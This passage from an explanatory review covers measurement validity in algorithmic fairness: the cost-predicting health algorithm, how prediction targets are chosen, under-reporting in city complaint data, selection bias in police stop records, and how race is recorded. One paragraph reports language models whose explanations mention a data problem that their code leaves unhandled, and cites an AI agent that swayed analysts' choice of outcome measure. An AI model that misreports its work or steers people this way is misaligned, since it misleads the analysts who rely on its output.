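- Hypothesis validity means that the results support what researchers already believe about the construct. People of lower socioeconomic status tend to have worse health, and a measure of status should show this.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measurement. Many US school districts used test-based scores in decisions about teachers' jobs, which encouraged teachers to teach to the test.

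Validity is a matter of degree, and a measure can do well on one kind and badly on another. The Neighborhood Atlas version of the Area Deprivation Index predicted illness fairly well overall, but it depends almost entirely on home values and income, so it fails on content validity. Agreement between measures can also mislead. Two reoffending scores based on arrests will probably agree, because both omit crimes that led to no arrest and include arrests of innocent people.

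Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as a construct whose meaning people dispute. On their account, ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring different things, because equalized odds and predictive parity operationalize different ideas of what a court owes defendants. Choosing between them is a decision about values, and stating that choice in mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to take part in it.

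### A health algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) became the standard example of a mismatched outcome. Many US health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year.

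The software in the study used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who decided whether the program would help.

Outside researchers rarely see how commercial software works, but this team had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with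 the same scores. The researchers calculated that the difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

The cost predictions, however, were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked calibration for cost, the kind of evidence Northpointe offered for COMPAS, would have approved the software. A check for demographic parity would have been even more misleading, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 18% of those the software selected for the program. Jacobs and Wallach cite the 18% as a sign of poor discriminant validity, but one can recognize the problem only by knowing how ill the patients were. Black patients averaged 1.9 active conditions and white patients 1.2.

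The explanation is that, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot account for the gap. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they were getting care late. Obermeyer and colleagues point to difficulty getting to a clinic, competing demands from jobs and child care, doctors' attitudes, and patients' distrust. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

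### Equal illness, unequal cost

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients and are equally ill, with an average of four chronic conditions. Each condition leads to $2,500 of care a year in A but $2,000 in B, because B's patients live farther from clinics. The average patient therefore costs $10,000 a year in A and $8,000 in B. A hospital uses software that predicts cost perfectly, and it offers extra help to everyone whose predicted cost is at least $12,000.

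| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Cost per patient in A | Cost per patient in B | Who gets extra help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | $5,000 | $4,000 | Nobody |
| 3 | 20 | $7,500 | $6,000 | Nobody |
| 4 | 40 | $10,000 | $8,000 | Nobody |
| 5 | 20 | $12,500 | $10,000 | A only |
| 6 | 10 | $15,000 | $12,000 | A and B |

Thirty patients in A and ten in B get help. If an auditor defines need as costing at least $12,000, the software makes no mistakes, and equalized odds and predictive parity both hold. If the auditor instead defines need as having five or more conditions, the same software, applied to the same patients, identifies all 30 of those in need in A but only 10 of the 30 in B.

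### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the error with a simulation. Using a cutoff at the 97th percentile, they replaced healthier white patients just above it with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used each patient's actual illness in the year the score was supposed to predict, which no hospital knows in advance, so 46.5% is a better measure of the mismatch than of what a new algorithm could achieve.

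A second experiment gives a more realistic idea. The team trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, each with a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Avoidable costs here are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions found in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
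|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones, and which matters more depends on what the program is for. Cost was a defensible target because hospitals run these programs partly to save money. But the programs mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce spending overall, so even a hospital that cared only about money would have a reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs.

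Doctors corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the most predicted conditions within the same score bands.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced future cost with an index that combined health and cost, but kept the same sample, inputs and training process, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

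*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the original software would have passed an ordinary check of construct validity, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. That is true if the construct is use of care, but the developers' stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs. Given that goal, Jacobs and Wallach's checks reveal the fault, but only if someone writes down the construct before running them.

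### Target choice since 2019

Earlier methods for reducing bias mostly adjusted the model or its cut-offs. Researchers have since developed ways to look for faults in the data and the target as well. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) used learning curves, which show how a model improves as it receives more data, to build a metric for detecting and reducing racial bias in health care datasets.

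Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turned discriminant validity, one of the seven kinds of validity, into a statistical test. The auditor names one or more acceptable proxies for the goal, such as grades for success at college, and an outcome the tool should not predict, such as race. After calibrating the tool's scores to each outcome, the auditor checks whether the tool's average error is larger for race than for every acceptable proxy. In Coston's admissions example, the tool passed for gender but not for race. A tool that fails the test may still be valid.

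The health-cost software might well have passed an audit with race as the forbidden outcome, since it predicted costs accurately. A more useful audit would treat cost as the forbidden outcome and illness as the goal, but the auditor would need good data on illness.

Diagnosis codes, the obvious source of such data, have their own gaps. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, studied 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood at enrollment, whether or not a doctor had requested it. Among people whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anemia.

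The researchers then trained models to pick out undiagnosed people who should be tested. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal results than models trained on blood tests. For diabetes, the whole difference came from non-white participants. Among non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetes-range results, the model trained on records found 32% and the model trained on blood tests found 89%. But the model trained on blood tests selected 74% of undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, compared with 26% for the model trained on records, and only about 3% of those it selected had an abnormal result.

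Checking models against later diagnoses can also favor the wrong one. Jeong and colleagues trained anemia models on four kinds of target. The model trained on diagnoses from the next five years ranked first at predicting such diagnoses but last at finding people who already had low hemoglobin. A developer who tests a model only against the kind of record it was trained on would miss this weakness.

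Developers now also hand some of these choices to language models. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, cite an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favor. Their own study concerns a related problem, in which a column records the right outcome under the wrong conditions. Patients who received intensive care may look low-risk because the care worked. A hospital that wants to predict who would do badly without extra help can train the model only on patients who did not get it, provided that the records capture whatever led doctors to give it to some patients and not others.

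Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for health care, child welfare and employment. Without a hint, none of the health care responses from the six older models handled the problem, and 2% of those from the five newer models did. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of responses across the three settings handled it correctly. Without a hint, 40% of the newer models' health care responses mentioned the problem in the text but did not address it in the code, so an analyst who reads only the explanation may wrongly believe the code handles it.

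### Testing a language model for bias

Tests of chatbots and other generative systems also try to measure constructs, such as bias or reasoning ability. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating these systems is therefore a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have worked on for decades. They adapt a four-level framework from political science: a broad background concept, a precise definition (the "systematized concept"), the instruments, and the measurements.

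Suppose a developer wants to know how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups. The background concept is the many ways people understand "demeaning". To systematize it, the developer chooses the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and lists patterns that a reader could spot, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The instrument could be annotators who follow written guidelines to count each pattern, and the sum of their counts is the measurement.

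Wallach and colleagues object that many existing tests try to measure a broad concept without first defining it precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, define a stereotype only in general terms and leave each crowdworker to decide, for example, whether a factually true generalization counts. Readers can't tell from a score which idea of a stereotype it reflects.

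The makers of a better bias test would state which groups and patterns it covers, which outputs were sampled and who judged them, and would then collect evidence of validity. People from the chosen groups might point out patterns the test misses, such as text that calls disabled people "inspirational". The makers could also compare the counts with a measure of hostile text in general, because near-identical results would suggest that the test detects hostility rather than demeaning language. They would also consider the consequences of using the test, since a company that suppressed output based on the counts might block useful answers to disabled people who ask for advice about their own lives.

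A language model used as a judge is also a measuring instrument, so its validity still has to be checked. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's kinds of validity to such models.

Wallach and colleagues tell developers who say they have no time or budget for social scientists that anyone can use the framework, though it is probably a good idea to talk to experts for high-stakes uses. They give worked examples but no experiment showing that tests built this way catch more problems. Still, writing down a definition and a list of patterns takes little time or money, and without them nobody can tell whether two bias scores measure the same thing. Gathering evidence of validity takes much more.

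### When a better target is out of reach

A hospital manager might still object that the better target is too expensive, does not exist or is just as unequal as the old one. Expense was not an obstacle in the health-cost case, because the hospital already had records of its patients' chronic conditions, but it would be an obstacle to giving everyone blood tests. Jeong and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of adding abnormal results from research cohorts or screening programs, where these exist, to the recorded diagnoses. In their data, this closed part of the gap.

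Sometimes no better measure is available. No court has a list of all the crimes people commit, so a developer cannot replace arrests with offenses as Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with illness. The developer can at least call the score a risk of arrest, which would discourage judges from reading it as a measure of dangerousness. Coston thinks developers who fail to establish validity should reconsider whether the task suits prediction at all. But a court that abandoned the software would still rely on arrests as a proxy, because a judge working alone would see the same arrest record.

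The new target is often unequal too. A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, and it is hard to guess which group's conditions are missed more often. Among UK Biobank participants with low hemoglobin, 57% of non-white participants already had anemia on record, compared with 36% of white participants. A developer who assumed that doctors always underdiagnose minority patients and adjusted for it would have made the anemia data less accurate. Blood tests can be biased as well. The standard diabetes test may read higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

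These problems are a reason to compare several imperfect targets, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and see which patients each would select. Where the targets select different patients, the hospital has to decide whom the program is for. None of these targets helps identify people who never see a doctor, since they have no recorded costs or diagnoses.

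## Who and what is missing from the data?

Like hospital records, the records of other institutions leave people out. A city's parks department hears about a fallen tree when a resident reports it, and police records describe an encounter only if the officer stopped someone. A model trained on these records therefore learns where the institution looked and who contacted it, as well as what happened, and acting on its predictions can widen the imbalance. Researchers can estimate what is missing, but every method depends on assumptions about the unrecorded cases.

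### Two districts with 100 fallen trees each

Suppose a storm brings down 100 trees in each of two districts. Residents report 90 of them in district A and 50 in district B. The city can clear 70 trees that week, and it divides the work in proportion to the predictions of a model trained on reports. The model predicts 90 fallen trees in A and 50 in B, so crews clear 45 of the 100 in A and 25 of the 100 in B.

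An auditor who has only the reports will find nothing wrong, because crews dealt with exactly half of the reported trees in each district. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which proposes a system for sorting complaints to New York City, has the same weakness in its fairness term. The term measures equity relative to the number of complaints, so any difference in how readily neighborhoods complain carries over into the result. The paper acknowledges this and recommends correcting the complaint data first, but leaves the correction for later work.

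If the city knew that residents report 90% of fallen trees in district A and 50% in district B, it could divide the number of reports by those rates, estimate 100 fallen trees in each district and assign 35 clearances to each. It would still have to send inspectors to find the 50 unreported trees in B.

Reporting rates are hard to determine. Fifty reported trees could mean that there were 100 trees and people reported half, or that there were 50 and people reported them all. Researchers call this the benchmark problem. Earlier studies of complaint systems mostly assumed that problems were equally common everywhere, or separately estimated how many to expect.

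### What repeat reports reveal

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) estimates reporting rates from resident reports alone. Several people often report the same fallen tree, and many cities log the duplicates. The first report establishes that the tree is down, so the later ones show how quickly people in that area report a tree that is known to be there.

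The model assumes that reports of a given tree arrive at random moments at a constant average rate λ, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The average wait for the first report is then 1/λ. In a Poisson process, the chance of a report tomorrow does not depend on how long the tree has been down or whether anyone has reported it already. The rate after the first report is therefore the same as the rate before it, and researchers never need to know when the tree fell. Their basic estimate is

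λ = (reports after the first) / (days observed after the first report),

with both quantities summed over all the reported trees. Observation of a tree ends when the city inspects or works on it, or after a fixed maximum. Cities may hurry to trees that draw many reports, but Liu and colleagues proved that the method still works if the end date depends on the reports received so far.

In the two districts, suppose each tree lies for ten days before someone removes it, whether or not anyone has reported it. The model then predicts roughly these numbers:

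| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen trees (unknown to the city) | 100 | 100 |
| Trees reported at least once | 90 | 50 |
| Reports after the first | 140 | 19 |
| Days observed after the first report, all trees | 609 | 279 |
| Estimated reports per tree per day | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Average wait for the first report | 4 days | 14 days |

If B had simply had fewer fallen trees and equally prompt residents, its reported trees would have drawn repeat reports as often as A's did. A tree that lies for ten days has a 1 − e^(−0.23 × 10) = 90% chance of being reported in A, compared with 50% in B. Dividing the 90 reported trees in A and the 50 in B by these shares gives 100 fallen trees in each district. This calculation requires knowing how long trees lie on the ground, but estimating the reporting rates does not.

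### Slow reporting in New York

Liu and colleagues analyzed 223,416 public requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020 with New York's parks department, where Bhandaram worked. Their regression estimates the reporting rate from the kind of problem, an inspector's assessment of the tree and the location. Residents took an estimated 2.2 days to report a hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days to report a similar one in Queens. The delays for illegal damage to a tree were 16 days in Manhattan and 31 in Queens, and for roots damaging sewers or sidewalks, 111 and 221 days. Brooklyn residents were slower still, reporting at less than half Manhattan's rate.

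The delays in days are less certain than the ratio between boroughs. To fit the data, the researchers had to add a component for trees that receive no further reports, and it covered 66% of cases. They left this component out when they calculated the delays, assuming that reporting followed a plain Poisson process.

The fastest census tracts reported about three times as quickly as the slowest. Reporting was faster in tracts with more residents per square mile, higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger white population, and slower in tracts with a larger Black population. Each association was small. For example, a one-standard-deviation increase in a tract's white share went with a 6% higher reporting rate. Together, however, they put downtown and midtown Manhattan far ahead of Harlem and the Bronx.

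Slow reporting was only part of the total delay. The city resolved the most dangerous cases within 2 days of the incident in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens. Bronx residents reported quickly, but the city responded slowly. According to Liu and colleagues, faster inspections and repairs could bring Queens, the Bronx and Staten Island level with Brooklyn, but matching Manhattan would also require faster reporting. The department was considering ranking jobs by when a tree probably fell instead of when someone reported it, and sending inspectors to areas where residents report slowly.

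Several checks support the method. Liu and colleagues tested it on storms, where they knew roughly when trees had fallen. The method also showed, as expected, that people report dangerous problems sooner. An analysis of more than 900,000 reports in Chicago again found large differences between neighborhoods, although some of the links with income and education differed from those in New York.

The method assumes that people report independently. A resident who sees that a neighbor has already called may not bother, so a neighborhood where people talk to each other could look slow to report problems. The method suits potholes and fallen trees, which many strangers pass, but not bedbugs in an apartment. It also works only if the city logs duplicate reports.

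*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses inspections instead. It combines 9.6 million complaints of 139 types, made to New York's 311 system over three years, with the city's inspection ratings. The ratings cover far fewer places and times, but the method treats them as the true conditions. A model trained on both estimates how often neighborhoods with the same conditions complain. Denser, richer, whiter and better-educated neighborhoods complained more, as in the tree study. Neighborhoods with older residents also complained more, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that tracts with older residents reported tree problems more slowly. A city should therefore check a correction estimated from trees before applying it to other complaints.

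### How police records can reverse a comparison

Cases missing from police records can distort comparisons between the people who do appear in them, whereas an unreported tree doesn't change the facts about the reported ones. Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 minority civilians in the same places. In each group, 100 are committing an assault and 100 are jaywalking. Officers stop everyone who is committing an assault, but among jaywalkers they stop only minority civilians. They use force in 30% of assault stops and 10% of jaywalking stops, regardless of race.

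| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by officers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped for assault | 100 | 100 |
| Stopped for jaywalking | 0 | 100 |
| Subjected to force | 30 | 40 |
| Force per stop | 30% | 20% |
| Force per person seen | 3% | 4% |

Officers used force against ten minority civilians who would not have faced it if they had been white. But the white jaywalkers are not in the records, so an analyst who compares force per stop will conclude that officers are rougher with white people.

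The political scientists Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, proved that comparing stops understates bias in this way whenever officers discriminate in whom they stop, even if the analyst has controlled for everything that made the two groups' encounters different to begin with. Their correction uses ρ, the share of stops of minority civilians that officers would not have made if the person had been white. In the example, ρ is 100/200 = 0.5. If a stopped minority civilian had been white, there is a probability ρ that no stop, and so no force, would have occurred. Otherwise the person would have faced the force rate for white civilians. If m and w are the minority and white rates of force per stop, the effect of race on stopped minority civilians is

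m − (1 − ρ) × w = 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.05,

or ten people out of 200.

The average effect over all stops, including those of white civilians, is harder to estimate. It depends on how much force the 100 stopped white people would have faced if they had belonged to a minority, and the records do not show which stops of minority civilians were the biased ones. If all 40 uses of force happened in unbiased stops, the answer is 40%. If officers used force equally often in both kinds of stop, it is 20%. Knox and colleagues turn these two extremes into bounds, the narrowest range of effects that is consistent with the records and their assumptions. With s as the minority share of stops, and m no greater than 1 − ρ,

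lower bound = m − w + ρ × w × s

upper bound = lower bound + ρ/(1 − ρ) × m × (1 − s).

In the example, s is 2/3, so the bounds are 0 and 6.7 percentage points. The true average is 3.3 points. The simple comparison of stops gives −10 points, which is far outside the bounds.

### The New York estimates

Stop records contain almost no information about ρ, the share of stops of Black civilians that were excess stops, so Knox and colleagues took it from two earlier studies of New York. One compared stops with past arrests in each precinct and implied that 32% of stops of Black civilians were excess stops. The other found that officers found evidence of the suspected crime in 3.8% of stops of white people and 2.5% of similar stops of Black people. If unbiased stops of Black people also led to evidence 3.8% of the time, and excess stops never did, excess stops would make up 34% of stops of Black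 people. If some excess stops did lead to evidence, their share would be larger.

The researchers then reanalyzed about five million stops from 2003 to 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had used to compare force against people of different races. Officers used force against Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times. The estimated share of these cases that were discriminatory is about 10% if we assume officers showed no bias in whom they stopped, and 39% with the correction. For handcuffing, the correction raises the estimate from about 10,000 people to about 56,000.

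Two later notices correct errors in the article. The *Erratum* (2020) lowers the corrected estimate of extra cases in which officers pushed Hispanic civilians against a wall from at least 26 to at least 22 per 1,000 encounters; the uncorrected estimate was 2.4. The *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a table of bounds for Black civilians used a ρ of 0.35 instead of 0.32, which changes the numbers slightly but not the conclusions.

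In a separate reanalysis, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) also found that ignoring the selection may severely understate the disparity (*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*). They prefer to estimate a risk ratio, which needs weaker assumptions. In the example, minority civilians face 1.33 times the risk of force (4%/3%), although the ratio per stop is only 0.67.

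Knox and colleagues' correction assumes that officers report every use of force and never stop someone only because that person is white. The bounds also assume that force is at least as likely in the stops officers would make regardless of race as in the biased ones. This could fail if the officers who make the most biased stops are also the most violent, and a simple comparison of stops could then overstate the average effect. The 39% figure concerns only minority civilians, so it does not need this second assumption, but it adds another, that officers working in the same recorded circumstances are equally likely to meet minority civilians.

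### Which officers meet whom

Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, examined that last assumption. Suppose one officer patrols the blocks of a beat where more minority civilians live and is also quicker than colleagues to use force on anyone. Minority civilians will then suffer more force even if no officer treats them differently from white civilians in the same encounter.

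The researchers studied stops of males aged 17 to 26 over the same years, and compared only stops that matched on details such as precinct, season and time of day. They first added the missing encounters. For example, suppose a matched group has one minority stop and one white stop, both with force, so the gap in the rate of force is zero. If two white encounters without force are missing, then in at least half of the four encounters officers would have stopped a minority civilian but not a white one. Adding the two missing encounters lowers the white rate of force from 1 to 1/3 and raises the gap to 2/3.

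Next they asked how much the odds of meeting a minority civilian could differ between officers in matched circumstances before the evidence of discrimination stopped being statistically significant. With the level of bias in stops set at 0.34, the odds could differ by a factor of 1.33. This is a small difference, equivalent to one officer having a 50% chance that the next encounter is with a minority civilian and another having a 57% chance. According to census data, 77% of the encounters took place in areas mixed enough to allow a difference of about this size.

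Nobody has shown that officers differ this much. Leavitt and colleagues also note that even if officers differed by more than this, most of the values they cannot rule out would still mean more force against minority civilians. But the 39% estimate is sound only if officers in the same circumstances meet about the same mix of people, which cannot be confirmed from stop records.

### When the records are good enough

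Knox and colleagues' argument seemed to undermine any study that relies on records produced by earlier, possibly biased decisions. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, replied that researchers can still use such records to answer a narrower question, especially when a different person makes the later decision. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads a police file and decides whether to bring charges. Even if the police were biased in whom they arrested, researchers can ask separately whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the file had described someone of another race.

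Answering this question depends on two conditions. The first, subset ignorability, means that among arrested people who match on everything the analyst has adjusted for, the race the prosecutor sees must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide if the person were seen as Black or as white. This holds if the analyst has all the information that influenced the prosecutor. The second, overlap, requires every kind of case to include both Black and white people.

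The researchers simulated cases in which both police and prosecutors discriminated. Their estimate of the prosecutors' bias was accurate when the analysis included the police report, however biased the arrests were, but too low when they left the report out. They then analyzed 25,918 felony arrests in one large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people arrested and 50% of the white people. After adjustment for criminal history, alleged offense and other details, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black people, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

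This evidence is only about prosecutors. If police arrested Black people on weaker grounds and wrote harsher reports about them, a prosecutor who treated every file alike would pass that bias on.

The jaywalking example shows why the two teams can both be right. If the records list the offense, an analyst can compare assault cases and find that officers used force on 30% of each group. That correctly shows no discrimination after the stop. Knox and colleagues' 5 points are also correct, because they count the force that followed from stopping only minority jaywalkers. (Jaywalking stops fail the overlap condition, since none involves a white person.)

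Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, their reply to Gaebler, that an officer's suspicion or mood affects both the decision to stop someone and the decision to use force, yet rarely appears in the stop record. If officers also discriminate in stops, subset ignorability holds only if separate biases happen to cancel exactly, and there is no reason to expect that.

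The answer quotes an early version of Gaebler and colleagues' paper, in which they wrote that the results held whether one person or two made the decisions. In the later version, they acknowledge that this approach is hard to apply to police use of force, because the same officer usually decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force. The two teams therefore disagree less about force than their papers suggest. Gaebler and colleagues have the better argument on charging decisions, provided the analyst's data include what the prosecutor read.

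### Counting the people officers do not stop

The surest remedy is to collect the missing data. Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to record every passing car, or a random sample, and matching license plates to police records. Analysts could then calculate force per driver seen instead of force per stop, without guessing ρ. They would still need to adjust for what officers could see, such as the driver's speed and the condition of the car, but the cameras would capture most of that. Highway cameras would not work for the New York data, which covers pedestrians, but body-worn cameras might if officers left them running between stops.

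## What does a race variable measure?

Police stop records usually have a column for race, and fairness metrics rely on it. ProPublica's comparison of Black and white defendants used the races that the Broward County Sheriff's Office had on file. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) reports that Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, did not know how the county had decided them. Some police forces ask the person, some copy a state record and some let an officer judge by eye. In Wisconsin, the sociologist Pamela Oliver found that a person's recorded race can differ between records in a single jurisdiction.

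### A social relation stored as a trait

Sociologists regard race as a position that people and institutions assign to one another, which then affects where someone lives, who hires them and how the police treat them. The effects are real, but the categories, unlike blood types, depend on who is classifying and where. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that a person of mixed African ancestry may count as Black in the United States and as "coloured" in South Africa, while in Australia "Black" refers to Aboriginal people.

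Racial categories also change within a country. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, describe two US court cases about who was white enough to become a citizen. The court rejected a Japanese applicant in 1922 for not being Caucasian, then rejected an Indian applicant in 1923 who was Caucasian, ruling that he was not white. In the census, someone with one Black great-grandparent could be an "octoroon" in 1890 and a "Negro" in 1930. Census takers decided people's race until 1960, when people began to classify themselves. Since 2000, respondents have been able to choose more than one race. The federal standard counted people of Middle Eastern descent as white until a March 2024 revision gave them their own category, which agencies have several years to adopt.

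A race column therefore records a decision that somebody made at a particular time, under particular rules. Benthall and Haynes recommend storing who made it, when and in what circumstances. Hanna and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Wendy Roth, separate several things the column might contain:

| What it records | How researchers collect it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Voting, social networks |
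| Self-classification | A box the person ticks on a form | Population change, disease rates |
| Observed race | An interviewer's or official's judgment | Discrimination, policing |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin color, hair, facial features | Discrimination by appearance |

Using the wrong measure of race distorts the measured gap between groups. Suppose officers stop 10% of the people they see as Black and 5% of everyone else. Of 1,000 people they see as Black, 100 would identify as another race on a form, and of 1,000 people they see as something else, 100 would identify as Black. By observed race, the gap is 5 percentage points. By self-classification, the stop rates are 9.5% and 5.5%, so the gap shrinks to 4 points even though the officers' behavior is the same.

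Race might even change in response to the outcomes that researchers want to explain. The sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner found that people's recorded race sometimes shifted after events such as going to jail or receiving welfare. Critics attributed the shifts to errors in the survey data. However, a Hungarian study similarly found that people of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma when they were in economic hardship. If the effect is real, a table of incarceration by race partly reflects how incarceration changed people's recorded race.

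### Two proposals

Hanna and colleagues want researchers to keep using racial categories but to treat them as measurements that need defending. Authors should explain why they chose a set of categories and, where possible, collect more than one measure of race. They should also study racism as well as race. For example, Rashida Richardson and colleagues examined 13 places with predictive policing and found that in nine of them the software used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, biased or otherwise illegal practices. That finding did not need a race column. Hanna and colleagues also object that group metrics treat groups as interchangeable, as if equalizing a number for one were the same task as equalizing it for another. (Whether race can have a causal effect at all is a separate dispute.)

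Benthall and Haynes argue that a system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, while one that uses race reinforces categories that people created to rank each other. They suggest letting software find the segregated groups instead. For each neighborhood, it would add up facts about residents that lead others to assign them a race, such as skin tone, class and ancestral origin. Principal component analysis would then find the mix of features that varies most between neighborhoods. The software would score each person on that mix, split people into two groups at a threshold, and use these groups instead of race in a fairness metric.

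Hanna and colleagues reply that race exists as a social fact, so measuring something like race avoids the problem without solving it. They add that groups based on housing may be of little use for studying courts or employers, and that people will interpret the new groups as races anyway. Another problem is that if neighborhoods differ most by income, the software will separate rich from poor, and a lender that turns away Black applicants at every income could look fair on a metric that compares those groups. Benthall and Haynes concede that their groups might not match recognized races, though they think a mismatch could reveal forms of segregation nobody has named. They did not test their method, whereas auditors can already follow Hanna and colleagues' less ambitious advice.

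### What fairness papers do

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, checked how often researchers explain their categories. They read 60 fairness papers that mentioned race, from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of the conference now called FAccT. Twenty-four used specific racial categories, with 14 different schemes among them. Eleven of those papers compared only Black and white people, and none used the exact categories of the US census.

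Only nine of the 24 papers gave any reason for their choice, and only three explained how they handled multiracial people. One of those three put them in a "mixed" group, one counted them as "other" and one dropped them. Another paper in the sample had no sensitive attribute in its data, so it used the first yes-or-no column instead.

These choices can decide whether a system passes an audit. Suppose a lender approves 45 of 100 white applicants, 30 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 Asian applicants. Comparing white with Black applicants shows a 15-point gap. Comparing white with non-white applicants shows no gap, because the lender approved 90 of the 200 non-white applicants, also 45%. Abdu and colleagues warn that a company could pick its categories to pass an audit.

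The count covers one conference in its early years, and a single author coded the papers. Mickel still relied on it in 2024 and proposed a standard form for dataset makers to record which categories they chose and how they assigned people to them.

### Intersectional groups and shrinking samples

Intersectionality, a term from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, is the idea that forms of disadvantage combine, so that what Black women face is not simply what Black men face plus what white women face. Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, reports the criticism that fairness research examines one attribute at a time, a habit inherited from US discrimination law.

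Checking race and sex separately can miss a large gap. If equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply to a college, and it accepts 60% of the Black men and white women but only 40% of the Black women and white men, it accepts 50% of each race and 50% of each sex.

An auditor could check every combination, but the samples soon become too small. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 applications, and the true acceptance rate is 50% in every group. The last column below shows how far the measured rate could easily stray from 50% by chance (the 95% margin of error).

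| Group | Applications | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | ±1 point |
| Black applicants (12%) | 1,200 | ±3 points |
| Black women (half of these) | 600 | ±4 points |
| Black women over 50 (a quarter of these) | 150 | ±8 points |
| Black women over 50 with a disability (a tenth of these) | 15 | ±25 points |

Halving a margin of error takes four times as many records. Equalized odds makes the problem worse because one of its comparisons includes only qualified applicants. If a fifth of the last group is qualified, the auditor has three people from that group for this comparison.

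Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Five racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and disability status make 80 combinations. With the usual 5% significance test, about four of them will look unfairly treated even if the system treats everyone the same.

Some researchers merge small groups to get enough records, which hides the people the check was meant to examine. Statisticians can instead use a multilevel model, which pulls the estimate for a small group toward what its race, sex and age separately would predict. This makes the estimates more stable, but when a group has few records, the model assumes that the combination has no effect of its own, which is what the auditor wanted to test.

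### When nobody records race

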